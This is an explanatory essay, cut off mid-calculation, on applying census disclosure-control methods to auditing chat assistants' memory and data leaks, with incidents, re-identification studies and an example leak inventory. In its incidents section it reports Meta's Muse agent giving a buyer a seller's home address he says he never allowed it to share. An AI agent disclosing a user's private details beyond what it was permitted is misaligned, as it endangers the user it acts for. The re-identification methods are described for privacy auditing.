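# Lessons from official statistics for stopping chat assistants from leaking user data across sessions

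## What statistical offices and chat assistants hold and release

Statistical disclosure control is the set of methods national statistical offices use to measure and limit what their published data reveal about individual people. US agencies call it disclosure avoidance or disclosure limitation. A census office owes the public detailed figures and each respondent confidentiality, and these duties conflict because every figure is based on people's answers. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Tore Dalenius gave the study of this problem a scientific basis in the 1970s. Offices have since learned a lot about how published figures can expose individuals, partly from their own mistakes.

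Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini now hold comparable material, because people tell them about illnesses, debts and quarrels at work. The companies store those conversations, extract notes from them for later use, train models on many of them and publish figures about what people ask. Auditing an assistant for leaks is therefore much like deciding whether a census table is safe to print. Both tasks involve finding how a fact about one person could appear where it should not, and measuring how often it does.

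### What a census office promises

A statistical office runs censuses, which cover everyone, and sample surveys, which ask fewer people more questions. It often also receives records that other government bodies gathered for their own purposes, such as tax files. In *21st Century Statistical Disclosure Limitation*, Abowd and Hawes (2023), of the US Census Bureau, write that nations usually pass strong confidentiality laws, which limit access to identifiable answers and prohibit their publication, and separately regulate what information the government may collect and how it may use it.

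Section 9 of Title 13 of the United States Code protects the confidentiality of US census answers. It forbids Census Bureau staff to use the answers for anything but statistics, to publish anything that would identify a particular person's or establishment's data, or to let anyone except sworn staff examine individual reports. These rules apply to all answers, whether sensitive or harmless, and a breach can lead to up to five years in prison. Under Britain's Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007, a release identifies someone even if a reader can deduce who it is only by combining the release with other published information, so an office cannot defend a release by pointing out that it contains no names.

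Offices keep this promise while publishing two main products, tables and microdata. Tables give counts or totals, such as the number of people of each age and sex in each district. Microdata are files with one record per person, stripped of names and addresses. Researchers need them for questions they can't answer from the published tables.

The classic attack on tables is subtraction, or differencing. Suppose one table gives the total income of the five lawyers in a small town, and another gives the total for the four who are men. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the one woman's income, although neither table looks dangerous alone. Microdata are instead vulnerable to linkage, in which an intruder (anyone who tries to learn about a particular person from the data) matches a combination such as age, place and occupation against another list that includes names. The defences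 differed because the attacks did. According to Abowd and Hawes, most offices wrote fairly simple rules for tables, such as rounding the numbers or withholding some of them, and more elaborate rules for microdata, which might also involve grouping ages into ranges or adding random changes.

The division between tables and microdata has not held up. The Census Bureau rebuilt person-level records from its own published 2010 tables, so a large enough set of tables can amount to microdata. Many confidentiality laws still rely on an older assumption that records are either identifiable, and an office must protect them, or "de-identified", and it may release them without further protection. Abowd and Hawes call this assumption false because any statistic drawn from a confidential source adds some disclosure risk. The same assumption appears in the privacy notices of chat assistants. Google, for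 instance, disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, which removes the account name but not what the user typed about themselves.

### Identity, attribute and inferential disclosure

Disclosure means learning something about a particular person from a release. Statisticians divide it by what the intruder learns.

Identity disclosure means finding out who a record belongs to. In a census file without names, a reader might recognise the only 29-year-old widowed vet in a rural county. In a released set of anonymous chats, a colleague might recognise the author from an account of an office feud.

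Attribute disclosure occurs when someone learns a fact about a person, and it can happen without matching anyone to a record. If a census table shows that all six men over 85 in a village reported a long-term illness, anyone who knows one of those men learns that he is ill. Similarly, if a visitor borrows a laptop, asks the assistant for a dinner menu and gets one "suitable for your kidney condition", the visitor learns that the owner has a kidney condition.

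Inferential disclosure occurs when released information lets an intruder guess something about a person more accurately, but not with certainty. If a table shows that 95% of households on a street rent their homes, a stranger can guess that a given household rents and will probably be right. If an assistant keeps recommending alcohol-free bars, an onlooker could reasonably guess that its user has stopped drinking.

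Dalenius's 1977 definition covers all of this, because it counts a release as a disclosure if it lets someone determine a person's value on some variable more accurately than they could without it. Taken literally, the definition makes nearly every informative statistic a disclosure, since a good table improves guesses even about people who never answered the survey. In practice, offices aim most of their rules at identity and attribute disclosure. Guesses are harder to deal with for assistants too, because a model trained on much of the internet can guess accurately about strangers.

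### How an assistant carries facts between sessions

A session is one conversation with an assistant, from its opening message to its close. The assistant's language model generates each reply from its trained parameters and its context, which is the text the surrounding software gives it. The model stores nothing from a session after it ends, so information from one session can reach a later one only through training or through what the software adds to the context.

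Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a set of tests for the misuse of memory, write the simplest design as

p = [M_u ‖ q]

where M_u is a list of stored statements about user u, q is the user's new question, and the bars mean that the software joins the two pieces of text. The model generates its answer from p. If the list contains "is vegetarian" and "is going through a divorce", both statements sit in front of the model when the user asks for a soup recipe, and it depends on the model whether the divorce comes up.

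The stored text comes from several sources. Saved memories are notes that an assistant writes about a user, on request or unprompted. Some assistants also condense past chats into a running summary. Others search the stored chats when needed and copy relevant passages into the context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Assistants increasingly draw on email, photos and files, which usually contain far more than the context can hold. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* says a user's emails and photos exceed it by orders of magnitude, and describes software that selects and condenses the parts that seem relevant.

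ChatGPT has gone through most of these designs in two and a half years. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the April 2024 version wrote notes during a conversation, mostly in response to strong cues such as a request to remember something. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that drew on the user's chat history. The current version, from 2026, uses that process to build a picture of the user from many conversations and revise it over time, so that a trip first recorded as planned is later recorded as past.

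In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) found that the 2025 version of ChatGPT's memory had stored a home town, hobbies and a long professional profile. It also held the type of phone, the age of the account and the average length of messages, none of which anybody had typed into a chat. OpenAI has since replaced that design, but the example shows that an assistant's memory can contain more than its user chose to say.

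As of late 2026, the companies' own pages describe broadly similar memory systems that differ in ways that matter to an auditor. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can use past chats, saved memories, standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves memory as separate topics during the conversation and, on paid plans, can also search old chats. Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer tasks, uses the same memory when it runs in the cloud; Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of drafting an update for a manager whose preferences the user once described in chat. According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini determines for each question whether instructions,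 past chats or connected apps would help, and the feature is unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria.

The companies handle sensitive information differently. By default, Claude stores nothing about health, ethnicity, religion or politics, and Anthropic says it never saves government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status, even on request. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats whenever its Memory setting is on. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory can include sensitive information that the user shares.

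Some assistants can keep memories separate within a single account. Each project in Claude has its own memory, and ChatGPT offers a setting that confines memory to one project. Other designs separate one user's data from another's. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a personal agent that runs on a separate virtual machine for each user, where other people's agents cannot reach it or the user's data. This separation matters a great deal because Muse sends email, makes purchases and acts on details its user mentioned only once. Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace product, keeps memories in a hidden folder of the user's own mailbox, under the same security rules as the mail. Meta's older assistant, Meta AI, can share remembered details across all the accounts that a person has linked. These are the companies' descriptions of their designs, and an audit would have to test them.

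Users are most likely to be wrong about what an assistant still holds after they delete something. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Claude also keeps memories after the chats that produced them are deleted, although under its earlier design, deleting a conversation removed it from the summary too. Google tells Gemini users to delete a chat if they want it to stop shaping later answers, but it keeps chats that human reviewers have already seen for up to three years, detached from the account. Users also cannot see everything an assistant holds. OpenAI states that its memory summary may omit details, and that the list of sources under an answer may not show every factor that shaped it.

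Training is a separate route, in which the company uses conversations to adjust the parameters of a model that serves every user. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT is trained further on people's conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI may use remembered information in the same way. Google trains on conversations while its Keep activity setting is on. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company uses consumer chats only if the user allows it or otherwise opts in, or if the conversation is flagged for safety review. Microsoft's consumer Copilot has separate switches for memory and training, so a person can refuse training and still have a personalised assistant. An auditor therefore needs to record both the memory and training settings.

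It is hard to say in general what a model retains from a conversation after training. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says that models do not store text like a database. That describes the mechanism correctly but does not rule out leaks. Lin and Slavković, in *Data Privacy in the AI Era and Implications for Survey Practice*, cite research showing that machine learning models can reveal parts of their training data.

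### Four kinds of leak, and how far the comparison holds

These routes produce four kinds of leak, and each has a rough counterpart in the prohibitions on use, publication and access in section 9 of Title 13.

| Kind of leak | What happens | Nearest counterpart in official statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Same-user leak | A fact from one of a user's sessions surfaces in another setting where it does not belong | An agency uses census answers for something other than statistics |
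| Cross-user leak | A fact from one user's sessions reaches a different user | Someone other than sworn staff sees an individual's form |
| Training leak | A model reveals a fact about a person because that person's data were in its training set | Published results computed from confidential records let a reader recover one of the records |
| Publication leak | A usage report or a released set of chats reveals something about a particular user | A table or microdata file exposes a respondent |

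The comparison with statistical offices fits best for leaks through material a company publishes. A usage report is a table, and a released set of chats is a kind of microdata. The company can review both before releasing them.

The comparison with official statistics is weakest for same-user leaks. Lin and Slavković informally distinguish privacy, a person's right to control information about themselves, from confidentiality, the holder's duty not to make that information public in identifiable form. A same-user leak can violate privacy without breaching confidentiality, because the user may be the only person who sees it. Willison once asked ChatGPT to dress a dog in a pelican costume and got a picture with a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", his home town, which the assistant had picked up from earlier chats. The sign was harmless while only he could see it, but posting the picture online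 would have told strangers where he lived.

How often this happens is uncertain. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 cases in which the memory held items irrelevant to the question, and the median model let those items distort its answer in 53% of cases. The researchers had searched for cases that make models fail, so the figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. It also includes any clear distortion of the answer, whether or not it exposed anything private.

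Another difference, which affects all four kinds of leak except publication leaks, is that a statistical table is fixed while an assistant writes a new answer to each question. The statistical office applies a protective procedure R to its confidential records X, reviews the result Y = R(X), and publishes the same numbers for everyone. A person using an assistant can choose each question after reading the last answer, and no one can review the answers in advance because they do not exist yet. Lin and Slavković, writing about the reuse of survey data by AI systems, argue that the risk there has become adaptive and cumulative, and that checking a release at publication is no longer enough. Their argument seems to apply more strongly to an assistant, because there is no single point of publication at which to check its answers.

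Free text is also hard to protect because any sentence in a conversation can contain anything, whereas statistical offices mostly protect columns of known content. Before storing a user's location with a Gemini chat, Google coarsens it to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. Census offices would be familiar with this kind of rule, but Google warns that the chat may still contain the location if the user or the assistant mentioned it.

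Census offices and chat assistants also differ in purpose. A census office aims to describe a population without describing anyone in it, so it can blur individual answers and still have a useful table. Blurring what a user has said would make an assistant worse, since someone who has mentioned being vegetarian expects vegetarian recipes. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore included 100 cases in which a good answer depends on memory, so that a model could not look safe by ignoring everything it had stored. An auditor likewise cannot treat a personal fact in an answer as proof of a leak, because somebody has to decide whether the fact belonged there.

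## Listing the ways data can get out and who might exploit them

An audit begins by listing everything an assistant sends out that draws on users' data, along with the intruder most likely to exploit each item. Statistical offices call these items releases. Anything missing from the list goes out unexamined, because reviewers check only what their organisation counts as a release.

### What counts as a release

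US statistical agencies' disclosure rules often leave out machine learning models trained on confidential records, although these models can also leak data. The rules mostly define releases as published tables, microdata files and other products for public use, which covered everything the agencies put out when they wrote the rules. Agency staff and visiting researchers can now also train models on the records.

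At the federal research data centres, approved researchers work with confidential records, and staff check their results before release. But the centres' governance documents do not settle whether the weights of a trained model (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are results for review or ordinary computer files. A researcher who wants to export a model trained on linked employment records may therefore face an objection from one reviewer but not another. The National Agricultural Statistics Service has a secure data lab and a disclosure review board, but its published policies have no explicit provision for models either.

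Agencies generally regard a system that answers one query at a time as less risky than a microdata file, because they can add noise to each answer and limit the number of queries. That makes sense for a system that returns counts and averages, but a model trained on confidential records gives much richer answers. Someone who queries it thousands of times can learn far more than any single reply contains. If opening an interface to such a model does not count as a release, nobody has to review it first.

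Widening the definition would help only if someone is required to act on the review's findings. Otherwise, an agency can accurately assess the risks of an interface and still launch the interface with no limit on queries. An inventory therefore needs to name, for each entry, a person who can block its release.

For an assistant, a workable definition of a release is anything derived from a user's data that the system, when working as intended, delivers to someone else or to the same user in a different setting. If the definition left out the same user, the audit would miss leaks between that user's settings. Releases include answers, messages that an agent sends, pages behind share links, transcripts that go to human reviewers, usage reports, trained models, and by-products such as chat titles the assistant writes (for example, "Options after bankruptcy"). The definition excludes theft and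 accidental exposure, which need a different kind of audit.

### Intruders in official statistics

Statisticians often split the risk that an intruder identifies someone into two factors:

Pr(identification) = Pr(attempt) × Pr(identification | attempt)

How likely an intruder is to try to uncover personal data depends on their motive, and how likely they are to succeed depends on what they already know and which other data they hold. Nobody can estimate either probability for intruders in general, so statistical offices write scenarios that specify who the intruder is, what they want and what they start with.

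In one common scenario, the intruder is looking for someone they know. A neighbour, an employer or a former husband knows the target's age, job and street, and uses these details to search for the target's record. The danger depends on how much the target stands out and on whether the intruder can be sure the target is in the data. A survey of one household in a hundred offers some protection that a census does not, because the target probably did not take part.

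A journalist or campaigner who wants to embarrass the statistical office has an easier task than someone looking for a particular person, because any victim will do. They can target the most unusual records, so a low average risk offers little protection. If each of 100,000 records has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a correct match, the chance of at least one correct match is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100,000, or more than 99.99%.

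Offices also plan for insiders, who share a household or an industry with the target and know things outsiders don't. If a table gives the combined turnover of a town's two breweries, each brewery can subtract its own figure to find the other's, but other readers can't work out either figure from the table. A lodger who was at home when the interviewer called knows that the household is in the survey, so sampling no longer protects the household from the lodger.

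The UK Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, uses a "motivated intruder" test to judge whether a reasonably competent person who wanted to identify someone in supposedly anonymous data would succeed. In the regulator's 2012 version, this person starts with no prior knowledge, uses the internet, libraries and public records, and may ask people questions, but has no hacking skills and commits no crimes. In *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, Grötzner and Tippe apply the test to text that people send to language models and count AI tools among the intruder's resources.

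Grötzner and Tippe's use of the motivated intruder test shows why it suits conversations. If a filter deletes a name but leaves a distinctive career history, an intruder can still identify the person by looking up the career. Grötzner and Tippe also measure the risk against everyone visible in public records, not only the service's other users. The phrase "head of IT" followed by a company's name points to one person, however many users have typed it.

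The motivated intruder test is a good standard for anything a company publishes, and some organisations hire people to play the intruder. At least in its 2012 version, the test is too lenient for material that acquaintances can see, because it assumes an intruder who starts with no prior knowledge and is therefore a much weaker threat than a husband or a colleague.

### The same intruders around an assistant

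A partner on a shared account is like a neighbour searching a census file, but with several advantages. The partner already knows whose data the account holds, so they don't have to search for the right record. They can ask the assistant anything, as often as they like, and they know enough to interpret hints that a stranger would miss. For example, if the assistant suggests a cheese board without soft cheese, a husband might guess that his wife is pregnant.

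A stranger on the same service can access only their own account. If the company keeps users' data properly separate, the stranger's main route to another person's conversations is the shared model, which may have been trained on those conversations. Like an intruder with a census file, the stranger could be looking for one named person or for anyone at all.

Official statistics have no close equivalent to the recipient of an agent's message, because a census office does not write to third parties on a respondent's behalf. The recipient may mean no harm and simply ask a question that the agent answers too fully. An auditor should still list such recipients, because their motive does not change the harm to the user.

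A buyer of chat data is like a researcher with a microdata file, except that nobody has vetted the buyer. A buyer with thousands of conversations can match details in them against customer lists or social media profiles. The data can reach a buyer without the assistant's own company selling it. The security firm Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing traceable web addresses and login details, and third parties used those addresses and login details. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* that Dragos found some marketplaces for model access looking at customers' prompts without authorisation.

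Other intruders work inside the process. Grötzner and Tippe treat the AI provider as an intruder that runs the service faithfully but studies what people type. They also point out that a lawsuit forced OpenAI to suspend its usual deletion of logs, so material that users expected to disappear can remain available to a court. Human reviewers are a more everyday case. According to Fortune (2025), four Meta contractors told Business Insider that users gave the company's chatbots their real names, phone numbers and email addresses. The contractors said that unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other technology companies. A reviewer who knows one of those users is an insider in the sense used in official statistics.

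### Leaks from security faults

When learning from past incidents, it helps to ask first whether the data would still have got out if every part of the system had worked as intended. If not, the cause was an ordinary security fault. Rounding, suppression and noise do not fix such faults, just as they would not protect the records of a census office that left its filing cabinets unlocked.

In the best-known case, on 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's chats in their own history. OpenAI took the service offline and traced the problem to a bug in an open-source library that handled temporarily stored data. If the server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the data left behind could go to the next request on the same connection, even one from a different user. A change OpenAI made to its server that day greatly increased cancellations. The company said the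 bug might also have exposed payment details, including the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period.

Meta AI had a simpler fault. The security researcher Sandeep Hodkasia found that the service gave each prompt and answer an identifying number but did not properly check who was requesting them. The Freedom of the Press Foundation explains that Hodkasia could retrieve other people's prompts and answers by changing the number.

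The largest exposures have come from companies that connect users to the main assistants. 302.ai sells access to models including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews reported that the company had left 17.6 million files, about 22.7 terabytes, in online storage that anyone could open. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), they included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with dates of birth and home addresses, and conversations from a manufacturer's customer support chatbot. Cybernews thought the exposure was probably accidental and found no evidence that criminals had taken the files, which went offline after its researchers contacted 302.ai. 404 Media reported that badly configured storage at Chat & Ask AI, an app that also passes users' questions to other companies' models, gave a researcher access to 300 million messages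 from more than 25 million users.

Neither exposure is evidence of a breach at the companies whose models these services used, and an audit limited to ChatGPT or Claude would have found nothing wrong. Disclosure control can help only indirectly, by having companies store fewer or coarser details so that an open storage folder exposes less.

### Leaks through permitted releases

In 2025, shared ChatGPT conversations appeared in search engines without anyone breaking into the system. Users who created a link to a conversation could tick a box that let search engines find it, and some did so without understanding what would happen. Fast Company found about 4,500 such chats through Google. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI withdrew the option, calling it a short-lived experiment that had given people "too many opportunities" to share things by accident.

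xAI's assistant Grok had a share button that did not warn users their chats could become public, and Forbes counted more than 370,000 Grok conversations in Google's index. Meta's AI app published shared chats in a public feed, which search engines also indexed, and many users did not realise their chats were public. Google had earlier allowed shared chats from its assistant Bard to be indexed, but later stopped. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats* reports that at least 200 conversations with Anthropic's assistant appeared in Google's results, including CVs and health details.

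In all these cases, a user approved a release to one audience, but the link made it available to another. A statistical office would treat a file for named researchers and a file for the public as separate releases and review each one. An inventory for an assistant should likewise list "anyone who has the link" and "anyone who searches" as separate releases, each with its own review.

Meta's Muse agent could leak the addresses of shared pages in a less obvious way. TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* explains that each page's web address contained a descriptive title and a random identifier long enough to resist guessing. But Muse put both in the hostname, the part of an address that a browser has to look up in the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. Some companies record these lookups and sell searchable copies,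 so opening a shared page could add its full address to those records.

The security firm Claroc searched one such collection and found more than 6,800 addresses. Its researchers opened a few hundred of the pages. Most were unremarkable, but some contained material apparently meant for few readers, such as a small-business owner's loan application and an investor's report with mortgage amounts. Claroc did not ask the people concerned what they had intended to share, and it found no evidence of misuse. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had described Muse as built for privacy and security from the start. After Claroc's report, Meta said that the feature created pages for people with the link, and paused it while considering how to make the links harder to discover.

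This incident was partly a security fault, because access to the pages depended on a secret that Muse's own design exposed. But the titles were also a release that would have needed review even if every page had required a password, because they often revealed the subject of the conversation. Meta's pause dealt with only part of the problem. Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026) reports that 40 pages researchers tested no longer opened, but that their addresses stayed on record. Similarly, a statistical office that withdraws a table cannot recall the copies.

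Another Muse incident, in late September 2026, involved only ordinary messages. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let the agent sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* that Muse agreed on a deal and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived, Muse replied that Robb was there, though Robb knew nothing about the visit. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), Robb had entered the address as the pickup location but said he never allowed Muse to share it.

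Meta contacted Robb about what had gone wrong. When *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) described the case, Meta was still investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on authorisation it already had. The answer affects who was at fault, but an audit of releases should catch the problem in either case. Access control would not have stopped the leak, because the address left the system in a message that the buyer was supposed to read. It counts as a same-user leak because Robb's own agent sent the message.

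This record is a poor guide to how often each kind of leak happens. Security researchers and journalists found most of these incidents, and they resemble the intruder who will take any victim, not one who targets a particular person. A man who learns about his wife's debts from a shared account probably won't tell a newspaper, and the company can't tell his questions from hers. An auditor who ranked channels by press coverage would put storage faults first and might omit shared accounts.

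### An example inventory

Suppose an assistant called Hobart has two million users. It saves memories, reads connected email and calendars, answers through a kitchen speaker and has an agent that can write to other people. Hobart's company trains its model on chats unless users opt out, and publishes a usage report every quarter. A separate list for the security team covers the company's backups, temporary files and storage folders, and the logs of any firms that resell access to Hobart.

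Each row of the inventory summarises a longer scenario. For the agent's messages, the auditor might imagine a buyer who knows the seller's first name and neighbourhood from a listing, can write as often as they like, and asks for the address, a phone number and a time when someone will be home. The seller would want the buyer to have the address after accepting an offer but not before, so a test has to check when the agent gives it out as well as whether it does.

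The row on the company's shopping app is based on a weakness found in real products. Sataua notes that users can stop ChatGPT and OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, from sharing memories, but this does not automatically delete what the agent has already received. An inventory that listed only the current settings would miss the copy the agent still holds.

| Release | What it can carry | Likely intruder and what they start with | Kind of leak | Who can hold it back |
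|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that draw on saved memory | Health, debts, plans, family quarrels | Partner on the same account, who knows the user well and can ask repeatedly | Same-user | Head of memory |
| Spoken answers from the kitchen speaker | Appointments, contents of email | Visitor or child who hears a reply or asks a question | Same-user | Head of memory |
| Messages the agent sends | Address, phone number, times at home | Buyer, recruiter or landlord, who knows what a listing or CV shows | Same-user | Head of agents |
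| Memories copied to the company's shopping app | Income, pregnancy, sizes, past purchases | Someone else in the household who uses the app and sees its recommendations | Same-user | Head of memory |
| Answers from the model after training | Rare details from users' chats | Stranger on the same service, with a target's name or no target at all | Training | Head of training |
| Shared pages, with their titles and addresses | Whole conversations, uploaded files | Motivated intruder who starts with no prior knowledge and will take any victim | Publication | Head of sharing |
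| Quarterly usage report, by town and occupation | Counts of topics such as divorce or addiction | Colleague who knows that the town has only one vet | Publication | Chief statistician |
| Transcripts for outside reviewers | Full chats without account names | Reviewer who recognises a neighbour or employer from the details | Publication | Privacy officer |

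## Measuring who can be singled out

An inventory shows where users' data can leak, but not how many users an intruder could single out from that data. Statistical offices estimate this number from the data before anyone attempts an attack. They choose quasi-identifiers, which are facts such as age, place and occupation that do not name a person but can single one out in combination. They then count how many people share each combination.

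### Unique in the sample, unique in the population

The best-known standard based on such counts is k-anonymity, which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney set out in 2002. A file is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it is shared by at least k records. If k is 5 and the file contains a divorced female doctor aged 38, it must contain at least four others like her, or the office has to remove detail, perhaps by replacing exact ages with ranges. K-anonymity limits identity disclosure but not attribute disclosure, because all five doctors might have the same illness.

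For a sample survey, k-anonymity can be stricter than necessary. Suppose a survey of one person in ten includes only one divorced female doctor aged 38. Her record is a sample unique, because no other record in the file has the same combination of traits. She is a population unique only if nobody else in the country has that combination. If ten other women in the country fit the description but were not surveyed, an intruder who knows one of the eleven and finds the record has only a 1 in 11 chance that it is hers.

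A census office holds everyone's answers and can count population uniques directly. An office with only a survey has to estimate them, and Skinner and Elliot (2002), in *A Measure of Disclosure Risk for Microdata*, argued that no existing method did this reliably for small samples. They proposed a different measure, the chance that a unique match is correct:

θ = (number of sample uniques) / (number of people in the population who share a combination with one of them)

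If a file has three sample uniques, and their combinations belong to 1, 4 and 15 people in the population, θ is 3/20, or 15%. An office with only a survey doesn't know the denominator, but Skinner and Elliot showed that it can estimate θ from the file alone:

estimated θ = πn₁ / (πn₁ + 2(1 − π)n₂)

Here π is the share of the population in the sample, n₁ is the number of sample uniques, and n₂ is the number of combinations that exactly two records share. For a 10% sample with 300 uniques and 200 pairs, the estimate is 30 / (30 + 360), or about 8%.

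The formula comes from a thought experiment. The office removes a random record from the file, puts it back with probability π, the chance its owner had of entering the survey, and then looks in the file for a unique match to it. The match is correct if the record was unique in the sample and went back in. If the record was one of a pair and stayed out, the office finds only the other member of the pair, which is a wrong match. The formula divides the expected number of correct matches by the expected number of all unique matches. A file with many pairs gets a low estimate, because pairs in the sample suggest that many of its unique records also match people outside it.

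Skinner and Elliot tested the formula on 1991 census records for about 450,000 people in one area of Great Britain. They used age, sex, marital status, ethnic group, economic status and country of birth, which allow about 4.3 million combinations. In 2% samples, the true chance that a unique match was correct was between 4.1% and 4.6%, and the estimate was off by no more than 0.1 percentage points on average. They suggested that a statistical office might require the estimate, plus a margin for error, to stay below a limit such as 10%.

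The measure has two weaknesses that matter for an audit. First, it is an average, so a file with a θ of 4% can still contain someone whom an intruder could match with certainty. *Record level measures of disclosure risk for survey microdata* describes a version for single records that estimates 1/F, where F is the number of people in the population with that record's combination. The second weakness is that the formula assumes everyone had the same independent chance of entering the sample. Skinner and Elliot give an extreme example in which a survey samples couples together and each couple shares a combination with nobody else. Every unique match would then be correct, but the estimate could be close to zero.

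### Failures with ordinary facts

Sweeney calculated in 2000 that ZIP code, date of birth and sex were enough to single out 87% of the US population. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) still cites that figure on its first page. The figure is so high because, by rough arithmetic, eighty years of birthdays and two sexes give about 58,000 combinations. If a ZIP code has 10,000 residents spread evenly over them, about 84% of the residents have a combination to themselves. Sweeney also bought the electoral roll for Cambridge, Massachusetts, and used it to find the state governor's medical record in a file without names.

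In August 2016, Australia's Department of Health repeated the mistake on a larger scale when it published the medical and pharmaceutical bills of 10% of Australians, about 2.9 million people, for 1984 to 2014. The file gave each patient's sex and year of birth, and each bill's date, state, price and treatment or drug code. To protect patients, the department had encrypted the identity numbers of patients and doctors, removed some rare events and randomly shifted every date by up to two weeks.

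Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and Vanessa Teague, of the University of Melbourne, broke the encryption of the doctors' numbers in September 2016 and told the department, which took the file offline. They then showed that an intruder could find patients without breaking any encryption. *Health Data in an Open World* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2017) describes how Teague began by searching for her own record. The file held 17,310 women born in her year. Only 59 of them had given birth in the same two years as she did, and 23 of those were in her state. None matched her children's exact birthdays, even allowing for the shifted dates. She was not in the file, but if she had been, the sort of facts found on a Wikipedia page would have singled out her record.

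The team then turned public facts about other people's children, operations and sports injuries into 43 searches. Seven produced a unique match, and the team thought three or four of those were probably right. That is far above the 4% in the British census samples, though the figures are not directly comparable, because the team chose people whose histories were public.

The team also made a false match, which shows why being unique in a sample is not enough to identify someone. They found a man of the right age who had a tuberculosis test around the time a particular senator had the disease. The test was so rare that they were fairly confident he was the senator, until separate national billing counts showed four such tests in that state, age range and period. For other patients, the same counts made a match more certain, so a table that looks harmless by itself can help an intruder confirm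 a guess.

Stronger blurring would not have made the file safe. More than 55,000 women were unique by their year of birth and the dates of their children's births. Shifting dates by up to 90 days, which would spoil much research on pregnancy, still left more than 9,000 of them unique. An insurer or a bank could single out many patients without dates, because nearly 900,000 of the 2.1 million patients with bills in 2014 had a yearly total of government medical benefits that nobody else in the file had.

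The government responded mainly by trying to stop people from testing its data. In September 2016 it announced a retrospective law that would make it a crime to re-identify published government data. A Senate committee split evenly over the bill, which never passed. The privacy commissioner concluded that the patients were "not reasonably identifiable" under the Privacy Act. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019), by the same team, adds that, as far as the team knew, nobody had told the affected patients.

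### What saved memories contain

An assistant's saved memories resemble a microdata file in which each user is a record and each note is a field. Outside researchers have counted what these notes contain by asking ChatGPT users to export and donate their data.

Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University collected about 1,200 such exports and found 12,112 memories from 766 users. A language model labelled each memory. Garimella's paper, *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, reports that about 65% contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. Names appeared in 14.6%, employers and other economic facts in 5.8%, locations in 4.2% and family details in 3.7%. The most sensitive group, which included addiction, domestic violence and immigration status, made up 0.7% of memories and came from 46 users. One memory contained a working database password from a student's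 homework, and others listed psychiatric drugs with their doses.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had given them ChatGPT data. Under the definitions in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, 28% of the memories contained personal data, and 7% contained special-category data, such as health or religion, which the law protects more strictly. But 91% of participants had personal data in their memories, and 54% had special-category data.

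An auditor needs the count by person, because an intruder who sees one memory can often see the rest. In Garimella's data, 577 users had at least three memories, and the labelling model rated 83% of these users at medium risk of re-identification and 2.3% at high risk. Nobody tried to identify them, so these ratings are a model's estimates and not a measured success rate. More than a quarter of the 766 users also had memories about other identifiable people, such as children, colleagues and former partners, whom a count limited to account holders would miss.

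All these percentages depend heavily on the labelling. In a check of 100 memories, Dash and colleagues' human annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with the model only 74% of the time. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, apparently used the same donors as Garimella but combined the notes from each conversation, which gave 7,051 entries. Their model classed 41% of entries as health disclosures but rated 82% of all entries "no risk", so it must have given that rating to more than half of the health disclosures. One reason may be that the health categories included age, sex and occupation.

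Users explicitly requested only 4% of these notes in Dash and colleagues' study, 5% in Zaman and Hoque's, and 0.6% in Garimella's. They are therefore unlikely to know what combination of facts their notes contain. The three studies cover the older saved notes, which OpenAI has since replaced, so an auditor would have to repeat the count on the current design.

### Counting the matches among users

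Suppose a service has a million users, and an intruder learns that one of them is an optician, lives in Leeds and is learning Italian. If 0.2% of users are opticians, 1% live in Leeds and 5% are learning Italian, the expected number who fit all three facts is

1,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1

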